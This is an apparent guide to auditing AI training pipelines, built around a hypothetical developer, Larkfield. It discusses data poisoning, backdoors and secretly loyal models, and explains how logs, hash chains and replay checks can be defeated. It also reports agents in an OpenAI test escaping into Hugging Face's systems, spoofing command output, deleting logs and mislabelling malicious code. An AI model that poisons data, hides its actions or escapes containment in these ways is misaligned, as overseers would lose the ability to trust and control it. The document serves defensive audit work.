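AI agents need separate consideration because they already do pipeline work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was using internally for work that included research and model training. Anthropic considered six ways the model might cause harm by acting on its own. Two directly involve the pipeline: leaving backdoors in code to help later models, and poisoning later models' training data. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, though higher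 than for its earlier models. It had not given the model permission to manage access controls, but wrote that it could not rule out any of the six based on limited permissions alone.

Concealment may be the agent's main difficulty. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to complete a secret side task without being detected. When it reasoned at length, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. That rate is low, but it is for a model from April 2026, so an auditor should ask for the equivalent figure for the agents that have access now.

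For each control, the audit plan should name the hardest case it is supposed to stop. Larkfield might decide that its review rule must stop a lone employee, and that a separate control over checkpoints must also stop two people acting together. Larkfield may have to exclude a chief executive who falsifies records, since no audit available today can rule that out. The plan should then say so openly, because many readers of an audit opinion will assume the opinion covers the chief executive.

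### Honest mistakes that developers have reported

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that let the update through.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users in the trial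 seemed to like the model. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

Nothing in this account suggests an unauthorised change, and two-party review might well have passed every part of the update. OpenAI lacked a release test for a fault that its staff had already been discussing. Expert testing partly worked as a control, since the testers noticed something, but their doubts could not block the release. An auditor would class both as design flaws. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. An auditor could test that promise by asking for an example of a launch that testers' doubts have since delayed.

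Anthropic's mistake concerned the reasoning text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers check this text, often with automated monitors, for signs that the model is misbehaving. If the program that computes rewards also has access to the text, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the text weaker evidence of how the model is behaving. Anthropic generally avoids training on the reasoning in this way, but in its April 2026 report it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning text in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (individual practice attempts). These episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

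Anthropic does not know whether exposing reasoning text to reward code significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. A preventive control was missing, because keeping that text from reward code evidently depended on each training environment being set up correctly. It would have been safer to withhold reasoning text from all reward code by default and require approval for any exception. The detective controls were also weak, since the error reached three models.

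The error had precedents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT", or chain of thought, is another name for reasoning text) describes a separate technical error that exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, and a miscommunication that affected Claude Opus 4. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after it noticed the earlier Opus 4.6 error. This seems right, because an auditor who finds a deviation usually looks for the same fault elsewhere, and such a search might have found the larger exposure sooner. To its credit, Anthropic itself disclosed the error and conceded that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

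The Anthropic case also shows that a mistake in one place can undermine a control in another. Reasoning text is part of the defence against an AI agent that tampers with the pipeline, so a fault in reward code may weaken that defence without anyone intending harm. Anthropic already puts limited weight on it, and writes that monitoring a model's reasoning is not in general a reliable way to detect an attempt at harm. An insider could also make the same change deliberately, and it would look just like the accident. The auditor should therefore grade the missing barrier by what its absence lets through, regardless of the motive in the case that revealed it.

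### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide deliberate attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, and subversion, which makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for disrupting model training, which is a case of sabotage. In 2025 xAI reported unauthorised changes to its chatbot's standing instructions, which come closer to subversion. Developers measure performance constantly, so they are more likely to notice sabotage than subversion, which can leave performance unchanged.

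Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political bias the least worrying form of subversion, because testers can find it by asking about politics repeatedly. Backdoors are harder to find, and the researchers regard a sophisticated secret loyalty as the most severe long-term threat. A model with such a loyalty would need no trigger and would look for opportunities to serve the attacker in many different situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time could not scheme in this way but might soon be able to.

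Banerjee and Aarne also rank the possible attackers. Nation-states come first because they have strong motives, large resources and a record of similar operations. Insiders are "moderately likely" to attack, since the threat of prosecution deters some of them. Terrorist groups get the same rating but are less likely to succeed. Financially motivated criminals are left off the main list because stealing weights or demanding ransoms pays better. As for AI agents, Banerjee and Aarne again thought that the models of the time were probably not capable enough.

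These are judgements, not based on a count of past attacks, and an auditor shouldn't use them to excuse a weak control. Under the severity test borrowed from financial audits, a developer that lets one engineer replace a checkpoint has a serious weakness even if all its engineers are loyal. The ranking is more useful for deciding where to spend the audit's time. The ranking also makes the insider cases look more pressing than their "moderate" label suggests, because a nation-state could get in by recruiting an employee.

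Banerjee and Aarne give priority to poisoned training data among the routes of attack. Outsiders can poison pretraining data through the public web, though they can't be sure their material will survive the filters. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so poisoning them generally takes an insider, who can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet these smaller datasets less strictly. If so, controls are weakest where an insider needs to change the least data.

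Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because, they argue, such changes leave obvious traces. But their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise, which are sabotage because they damage the model. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed do no visible damage. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about an attacker who swaps the whole set of weights for a poisoned version, and they recommend cryptographic signatures on checkpoints. An auditor would be unwise to give checkpoints a lower priority because of the ranking alone.

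*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper places these loyalties on two scales. The first describes what activates the loyalty, from a narrow trigger to constant assessment of the context. The second describes what the model then does, from a single prescribed action to whatever it judges useful. A simple backdoor is at the narrow end of both scales.

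In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage harmful acts that would favour one politician, but only when a user already showed a particular kind of extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations where the user showed those views. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not, and in at most 1% where a different politician stood to benefit.

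The researchers then audited the models by conversation alone, using five techniques and giving the auditor different amounts of information. The auditor found nothing when told only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when also told what activated it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%, or five responses out of 30. Kwon and colleagues think that a loyalty to a specific principal is easier to defend against, because testers can list likely beneficiaries and probe for each, but in this experiment knowing the name helped only a little. Giving the auditor both the name and the activating condition raised detection considerably, but some untrained models then also produced answers that looked loyal.

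Inspecting the training data worked better. A separate language model rated random samples of 100 conversations for how concerning they were. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the mix, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Lamerton and Roger did not test audits that examine a model's weights, and their models are small by current standards. Even so, for this kind of attack, controlling who can add post-training data and having someone read it appear more promising than questioning the model afterwards. However, an executive who is also the principal may have authority over the people who read the data.

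### How little data a simple backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of training data the attacker controlled. This implied that bigger models would be safer, since even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

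The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models with each combination of settings. The poisoned documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish, a harmless fault, when a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

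The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the output is. They treated a rise of 50 as a sign of noticeable damage, and by the end of training the rises exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of a 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

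The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. When researchers trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", but Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments only went up to 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. The trend is a reason to worry about frontier models, but the experiments did not measure it in them. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

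The study also does not establish how much data a more complex behaviour would need, though Lamerton and Roger offer a partial answer. In their setup, the model learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger almost completely from fewer than 1,000 samples, but took much longer to learn the secret loyalty, which they attribute to the loyalty's complexity. An insider who wants a model to exercise judgement on someone's behalf probably has to add more data, which gives reviewers more chances to notice.

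The experiments resemble an insider's attack more closely than an outsider's, because the researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the filters. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned material. An outsider would then need to plant about 250,000 documents for 250 to survive. An insider who can add data after the filter has run still needs only 250, so where data enter the pipeline matters at least as much as the quality of the filter.

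### What counts as a significant change

Financial auditors set a monetary threshold and concentrate on errors that could exceed it, alone or together. The equivalent for a training pipeline might be a number of lines of code or a percentage of the data, but both work badly. A one-line edit can switch off a filter. Suppose Larkfield exempted from review any addition smaller than 0.01% of a 260-billion-token dataset. The exemption would cover additions of up to 26 million tokens, more than 60 times what Souly and colleagues needed.

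A limit on the number of documents is no safer. Although 100 poisoned documents failed in pretraining, a limit of 100 could still let an attack through, because Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough during a later stage of training. An insider who knows the limit can also split 250 documents into 25 additions of ten.

It makes more sense to call a change significant if it could affect the weights of an audited model, or the decision to release it, in a way that later checks might miss. This definition covers edits of any size to training data, filters, reward code, settings, the source of random numbers, checkpoints and the scoring of evaluations. It leaves out documentation and display screens if the developer can show that no training or evaluation program reads them.

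The GPT-4o update suggests that several changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. The full set of changes in a release candidate should therefore also count as a significant change, with its own tests and approval. That would help against an insider who spreads an attack over several small edits, but only if someone checks more than the average performance of the combined changes.

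The definition of a significant change only decides which changes need a second person's approval. Managers will object that it covers almost everything, perhaps 40,000 of the year's 50,000 changes at Larkfield, but Larkfield already requires a second approval for all of them. It can still vary the depth of the review, with a quick look for a corrected spelling in a log message and a specialist for a new reward function. The auditor can test a sample. The definition does not allow one person to make a change to an audited run alone because the change is small or urgent.

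## Checking that the record of the training run is complete

To test whether reviewers approved changes, an auditor picks some changes from the developer's list and asks to see the approvals. Suppose a Larkfield engineer edits a data filter directly on the training machines, without recording the change in the repository. The repository's 50,000 changes for the year are all genuine, but the auditor could examine every one without finding the edit. The auditor would also miss a training run that nobody logged. The auditor therefore has to test whether the list is complete before sampling from it, because even a larger sample can't include items missing from the list.

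Financial auditors look for omissions by picking a delivery from the warehouse's papers and checking that the accounts include the matching sale. This reverses the usual check, which starts from a sale in the accounts and looks for the delivery behind it to confirm that the sale is real. An AI auditor can likewise start from a file on a disk, a busy processor or a payment to a data supplier, and look for the matching record.

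An employee who forgets to log a run usually leaves these other traces. An insider who is trying to hide a run may delete them, so the auditor should prefer traces that the people who run the training cannot edit.

### What the inventory has to include

The inventory should list everything that could affect the weights of an audited model or the decision to release it. For each kind of item, the auditor needs a source other than the inventory to check for things the developer left out.

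| Item | What the list should include | Where to look for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | Code for training, data processing and starting runs, including personal copies that staff use | Code versions that the computing cluster actually loaded |
| Datasets and filters | Raw data, every filtered version, and the filters with their thresholds | Large files in storage; files that training jobs opened |
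| Settings | Data proportions, size of adjustments, random seeds, and changes typed in at launch | Settings that each job saved when it started |
| Reward models and graders | Every model or program that scores outputs, and the instructions to human raters | Network connections from reinforcement learning jobs |
| Checkpoints | Every saved copy, including those from failed and abandoned runs | A scan of storage for files big enough to hold weights |
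| Evaluation code | Questions, scoring programs, pass marks and test environments | Figures in release documents, traced back to the program that produced them |
| Outside data suppliers | Contractors, licensed sources and web-crawling services | The company's payment records |

Checkpoints are easy to lose track of, even when a company is searching hard for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company then tried to lock down the family of research models that had done most of the damage. By 23 July, staff had reported every job using those models as shut down. On 29 July, they shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use. The delay was only six days and looks like an honest oversight,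 but an insider who wanted to keep a doctored checkpoint would also choose one that hardly anybody used.

The inventory should also cover models that shaped the released one indirectly. Developers often train one model on text written by another, so a research model that never reaches customers can still influence one that does. OpenAI said it had not intended the main model in the July incident for production. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover whether that model would have contributed to production models in some other way, such as by generating their training data. The auditor should ask which model wrote each synthetic dataset and add that model to the inventory.

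### Building a lineage record

A complete inventory shows which items exist, and the lineage record shows which of them went into a particular model. The lineage record depends on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

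A file's name is much weaker evidence. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents tricked an internal software store into saving their own package under the name of a trusted test environment. Any job that later requested the trusted package by name could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. A job that requested the package by its hash and checked what arrived against it would have rejected the substitute.

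At Larkfield, a lineage record might begin with a delivery of 10 million documents, which the system hashes on arrival. A filter then removes 1.2 million documents, and the system records the hash of the input, the filter's version and settings, and the hash of the 8.8 million documents that remain. The next step mixes these documents with other sources, and its record must start with the same hash that ended the filter's record.

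If an insider adds 250 documents after the filter has run, the file going into the mix will have 8,800,250 documents and a different hash, so its record will no longer match the record of the filter's output. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. The auditor can also rerun the filter on the stored input and compare hashes, because most data processing gives identical output if the developer has fixed the software versions and the order of the documents. Data preparation is one of the few parts of the pipeline where an auditor can check a result exactly.

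The record for the training run holds the random seed and the hashes of the code, the settings, the mixed dataset and the starting checkpoint. The system hashes each checkpoint that the run saves and signs the hash. A digital signature uses a secret key to produce a value that anyone can verify with the matching public key, so it shows that a holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The receiving system checks the signature before a run resumes or a model is released, and rejects any file that fails.

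Signing stops an engineer from secretly swapping one file for another only if the engineer can't get the replacement signed. If Larkfield's signing program accepts any file an engineer gives it, a poisoned checkpoint will have a valid signature. A better design lets only the training system request signatures, and only for checkpoints from a logged run. The auditor can test this by requesting, with permission, a signature on a harmless file that no run produced.

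Only the review of changes can catch an insider who weakens the filter itself. The system will hash the weakened filter and its output as usual, so the lineage record will still be unbroken.

### Why weights need replay, and what replay can prove

A company that distributes ordinary software can publish the correct hash of each release for users to compare with their copy. A training run has no correct hash to publish in advance, because the weights change at every step and nobody knows beforehand what they should be. Repeating the run doesn't provide one either. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences grow. Two runs with the same code and data can therefore end with different weights and hashes. A checkpoint's hash can show that nobody has altered the file since the system saved it, but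 not that the right training produced it.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by replaying part of the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating an entire run would take as much computing as the original. The verifier instead takes one saved checkpoint, trains it on the data the developer recorded for the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

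Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out how to make that comparison despite the noise. Call the starting checkpoint A, the recorded next checkpoint B, and the replayed version C. The error is

distance(B, C) ÷ average of distance(A, B) and distance(A, C)

where distance means the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. If training moved the weights by about 10 units and the replay ended 0.3 units from the recorded checkpoint, the error is about 3%. The auditor sets a tolerance, perhaps by replaying stretches that everyone trusts. A tight tolerance produces false alarms, and a loose one lets more tampering through. An insider who edits the weights directly, and keeps the edit smaller than the normal noise, will pass.

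Replay covers only the stretches of training that the auditor selects, so Choi and colleagues also propose tests that need less computation and can be applied to every stretch. One relies on the fact that a model briefly fits examples it has just seen better than similar text it has not seen. If the developer claims to have trained on certain documents between two checkpoints, the model's predictions should improve more on those documents than on held-out text. In experiments on GPT-2 and other small language models, the effect was strongest at the first checkpoint after the documents appeared. The tests detected forged checkpoints and skipped data, and could add as little as 1.3% to the computation required for the run.

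A dishonest developer can also invent a history for a model it has already trained. The crudest way is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting point and that training barely changed them. Choi and colleagues counter this by making the developer commit to the random seed and the order of the data. Larkfield should therefore deposit both with someone outside the training team before the run begins.

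These methods are far better at catching large falsifications of the training data than small ones. Choi and colleagues aim to catch a developer that lies about a substantial fraction of its data, and they warn that an efficient check is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments are such a small difference. Replay could expose a company that secretly trained on a large forbidden dataset, but the hashes and document counts from data preparation are a better defence against a lone engineer who adds a handful of poisoned examples.

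The technique is also new, and both 2023 papers report that other researchers had found ways to fool the original replay scheme. Choi and colleagues tested their fixes against every published attack they knew of, but they describe the methods as heuristic and do not claim a proof. Reinforcement learning is harder to replay in practice because the model generates much of its own training material during the run. To replay part of a run, Larkfield would have to keep the original tasks, the model's attempts and the reward each attempt received.

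### Logs that reveal tampering

The hashes, signatures and seeds are only as trustworthy as the log that holds them. A common way to protect the log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. Here is a short chain from an invented night at Larkfield, with the hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
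| 1 | 02:10, run 7 starts from checkpoint A | none | 4f1c |
| 2 | 03:40, engineer 212 replaces checkpoint A with checkpoint B | 4f1c | 9ab0 |
| 3 | 03:55, run 7 restarts from checkpoint B | 9ab0 | d27e |

If engineer 212 later changes the second entry to "routine disk check", the entry's hash becomes, say, 61f8. The third entry still contains 9ab0, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. Deleting the second entry causes the same kind of mismatch.

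However, an engineer who controls the log can also recalculate the third entry in a fraction of a second, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The only remaining sign of the change is that the last hash is no longer d27e, and this helps only if someone else kept a copy of d27e. Removing the last entry is even simpler, because the first two form a valid chain by themselves. The outside copy should therefore include the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

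Larkfield could send these two values to its outside auditor every hour. They would reveal almost nothing about the training, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. An insider would still have up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. If an insider stopped the log altogether, the auditor would notice that the hourly message had not arrived.

An outside hash can prove that someone changed the log, but it can't restore the original entries. To preserve those, Larkfield needs write-once storage, which prevents files from being altered or deleted until a set date. The auditor should ask who can shorten that period, close the storage account or turn off the feed, since many systems give some administrator these powers. An executive can pressure any administrator who works for the company, so Larkfield should also keep a copy with someone neither of them can overrule, such as the outside auditor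 or a custodian who answers to the board committee. For an audit, it is safer to assume that an insider can damage any single log, and to make sure the damage will be detectable, than to rely on the "tamper-proof logging" that Banerjee and Aarne call for to protect AI infrastructure.

The July incident was a small example of why custody matters. Some of OpenAI's agents edited or deleted log files in their own working environments to hide evidence of cheating. According to METR, this did not affect the transcripts its investigators read, because a different mechanism had produced them.

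### An unaltered entry can still be false

The agents had more success when they falsified events before the system recorded them. In one case METR describes, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded the output as "SPOOFTEST" because a background program the agent had set up earlier had swapped in a different command. METR found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed. All were small, obvious tests, though METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

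A hash chain would not have helped, because it would have preserved the false output. Hashes and write-once storage can prove that an entry hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that it was true then. A human insider can falsify a record more simply, by giving "bug fix" as the reason for a change, just as one of the agents in the July attack labelled a malicious code change "isolated diagnostics".

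OpenAI plays down the tampering in its own report, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only that the agents never changed a log after the system had written it. An auditor facing the same disagreement would want to see a recording of the same command made at another point in the system.

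Comparing independent records is also the general remedy. If the training program logs that it loaded checkpoint A, the storage system should have its own entry showing that the job read checkpoint A. An insider who wants to lie has to falsify both records, which is harder if a different team runs each system. The auditor should give little weight to an entry supported only by the person whose action it describes. Proving that the reviewed code is the code that ran requires the same kind of comparison.

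### Accounting for the computing time

Training uses a lot of computing, so the auditor can look for unlogged runs by comparing the processor-hours available with those in the logs. Suppose Larkfield trained its model on 10,000 processors over 90 days. Those processors could supply 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million processor-hours. The logs record 21.1 million of these, so 0.5 million are unaccounted for.

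Those half a million hours could cover 500 small training runs of 1,000 hours each, even though they are only 2.3% of the total and a manager might reasonably call them a rounding difference. A 1,000-hour run might occupy 100 processors for ten hours overnight, and an insider might need only a short run of extra training on top of an existing checkpoint.

Most of the gap probably has innocent causes, such as broken machines and idle time between jobs, but Larkfield should have to show this. Power readings can help, because a processor draws far more electricity when it is training than when it is idle, and the engineers who start training runs seldom control the meters. If repair records account for 300,000 of the missing hours and power readings confirm that the processors were idle for another 170,000, the remaining 30,000 hours could still include 30 small runs. The auditor should ask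 about those hours machine by machine, starting with the times when power use was high and the log was empty.

Auditors also need to check the total. If Larkfield also rented 500 processors from a cloud company and left them out of the inventory, the calculation would miss another 1.08 million hours. Invoices and purchase records are the best place to look for unlisted processors.

An insider could also hide unapproved work by logging its hours under an approved run. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. If each processor achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run should take about 4.2 million processor-hours. If the log shows 5 million, the auditor should ask what the other 0.8 million were used for. The estimate is rough because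 crashes and slow connections waste time, so the auditor could detect a large diversion this way but not a run of 1,000 processor-hours.

Computing records cannot reveal changes that need no extra computing. An engineer who replaces a checkpoint or alters a reward function uses the same hours that the approved run would have used. Poisoned documents use very little computing. If 250 of them took up the same share of Larkfield's 21.1 million hours as they did of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models, they would account for about 34 hours, all within a logged run.

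An annual check would also give an insider months to remove the traces. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. Larkfield could automate the comparison of hours, run it every night and send any unexplained gap to the auditor.

### What METR could reconstruct from OpenAI's records

METR's investigation of the July incident is a rare case in which outsiders tested the completeness of a large AI developer's records and published the result. It was not a control audit, though, and it concerned how agents behaved in an evaluation more than how a model was made.

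Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. Their main evidence was transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25%. It estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, allowing for some missed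 matches.

OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, gathered with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. Some were also in the earlier set. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. It believed that agents in the new set had also written six of the other seven, and concluded that the set held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because some transcripts ended early and because resets of the agents' working environments had erased parts of others.

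This test checked completeness in the proper direction, from outside evidence back to the developer's records. METR could not have learned from the first 285 transcripts alone that they left out about 70% of the attack. The improvement also came about because OpenAI changed how it selected transcripts. Its staff first looked for what they already thought was relevant, then took everything that met a simple rule. An auditor should insist on the second approach from the start, since an insider's change is unlikely to match anybody's list of suspicious words.

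METR could not establish exactly when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. This gap would be serious in a control audit, because the auditor often has to know whether an approval came before or after a change took effect.

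The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board but could not rule this out. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR could have settled the question if it had had an independent copy of the board's latest hash, saved at an earlier date.

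The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of lying but was not confident that it would have detected one. An auditor who uses AI to search a developer's logs should therefore use a model from another source where possible, and plant known entries to test whether the model finds them.

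OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, its agents had first written a file to the shared software store in April and used it to exchange messages in May, during training. Even complete records for the chosen dates would therefore have left out how the behaviour began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators should also ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. In the July case, only OpenAI has looked into this. Its staff reviewed the models' reasoning from past training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computers had increased during one of the runs that contributed to the main model. So OpenAI has kept detailed records of at least some training runs, but METR's investigation did not check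 what OpenAI's staff found in them.

### What developers say they record

After the incident, OpenAI wrote in its August report that it was establishing a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments, covering accounts and permissions, networks, and the systems that manage its computers. It was also adding sensors to individual machines. OpenAI had long monitored its models' reasoning, but mainly in agents that help its staff write code. It has since extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every job in which a model can use tools.

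The word "establishing" suggests that coverage was uneven before August 2026. An auditor examining a model that OpenAI trained earlier that year may therefore find that records for some systems don't exist, and later improvements cannot supply them.

An auditor also can't take the inventory from the developer's list of models covered by its safety policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk processes to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models because of the risk that they get around oversight. A research model that staff use only for experiments might not be on such a list, even if its checkpoints or output later go into a product.

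Anthropic's disclosures are more indirect evidence. They include a figure for how often reward code received reasoning text by mistake. To calculate it, the company presumably had records of what that code could read in each type of task. An auditor could ask for the query behind the figure and rerun it on the original logs.

Most of the measures OpenAI describes are meant to catch an agent misbehaving or an intruder moving through the network. An engineer who copies an altered dataset into the right folder, using a valid account during working hours, may not trigger either kind of alarm. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the storage system recorded the file's old and new hashes, how long it keeps them, and whether the engineer's own team can delete them.

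## Testing who can reach training code, data and weights

An engineer who can alter a dataset and also delete the storage system's record of the change can defeat most checks on records. The auditor therefore needs to find out who holds each of these rights. Larkfield's written policy may give them to a few named people, but each system's settings determine who actually has access, and those settings tend to diverge from the policy as people change jobs and engineers create accounts for new programs.

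### Start from the system's own list

The auditor should get the list of accounts directly from each system, not from a spreadsheet supplied by the team that manages access. These systems include the code repository, the storage for datasets and checkpoints, the job scheduler, the log store and the cloud account that hosts them. The auditor watches an administrator run the query, or runs it through a read-only account, and saves the query with the result. To test whether the query misses any accounts, the auditor can ask for a new account with harmless rights and see whether it appears in the next export.

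The export has to show effective rights, meaning everything an account can do through all the groups it belongs to. A list of direct permissions would not show, for example, that an engineer can change a dataset because their group sits inside another group that has permission to do so.

The auditor then compares the export with HR's staff list and the list of roles that should hold each right. Larkfield says 500 people can change its training repositories. Suppose the export contains 612 accounts.

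| Accounts | Number | Question for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in approved roles | 500 | Does the job still require this right? |
| Staff who have moved to other jobs | 38 | Why did they keep the old right? |
| Former staff | 9 | Did anyone use the account after the person left? |
| Administrators outside the approved roles | 16 | Who finds out if they use the right? |
| Service accounts, which programs use | 45 | Who controls the program? |
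| Emergency accounts | 4 | Who can open one? |

At least 563 people can therefore change the repositories, and the service accounts may let in more.

### Joiners, movers and leavers

For people who joined during the year, the auditor checks that an authorized person approved their access before it began and that the access fits their job. For people who left, the auditor compares their last working day with when each of their credentials stopped working, because a company may disable the main login within an hour but forget a key stored on a training machine. Both records are electronic, so the auditor can check every leaver rather than a sample.

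Staff who change roles are easier to overlook than staff who leave, because they are still trusted colleagues. An engineer who moves from data filtering to evaluation and keeps both sets of access rights could loosen a filter and then adjust the test that might have revealed the change. Each right looks reasonable by itself, so the auditor has to look for dangerous combinations.

Former employees' accounts usually stay active through carelessness, but an insider who plans to resign can count on it to keep their access. Working accounts for nine former employees would be a weakness even if none of them had logged in.

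Many companies ask managers to confirm every few months that their staff still need their access. A manager who confirms 60 names in one minute has probably not read them. With permission, the auditor can test for this by giving someone access they obviously don't need and seeing whether the manager removes it. This catches inattentive managers, but not a manager who removes the planted access and deliberately leaves an accomplice's in place.

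A list of access rights exported in December will miss an administrator who gave themselves access in March and removed it ten minutes later. The auditor needs the log of every grant and removal during the audit period, and should look first at rights that lasted less than a day and rights that people gave themselves.

### Service accounts, emergency accounts and administrators

Service accounts can give people access that doesn't appear on any staff list. Suppose a program at Larkfield cleans new data every night, using a service account that can write to every dataset. An engineer who doesn't have permission to change those datasets but can edit the program could add a line that writes to any of them. The storage log would record only the service account's name.

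For each service account, the auditor should ask who can edit the program that uses it, who can read its password or key, and who can start the program with different settings. Anyone who can do one of these things effectively has the account's access. Larkfield could reduce this risk by issuing the program a credential only for a job that runs reviewed code, and making the credential expire when that job ends. AI agents may also work through service accounts, so each one needs a named person who is responsible for it.

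Emergency accounts give staff access when the normal login system fails. They usually carry very broad rights, which makes them attractive to an insider. A sound design requires two people to open one, alerts someone outside their team, and closes the account after a few hours. The auditor can test these controls by agreeing on a time with senior management, opening an account without warning the people who should receive the alert, and timing their response.

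The auditor should also match every use of an emergency account during the year to an incident. A matching incident is only weak evidence that the use was legitimate, because an insider can crash a training run to create one, so the auditor also has to review what the person did with the account.

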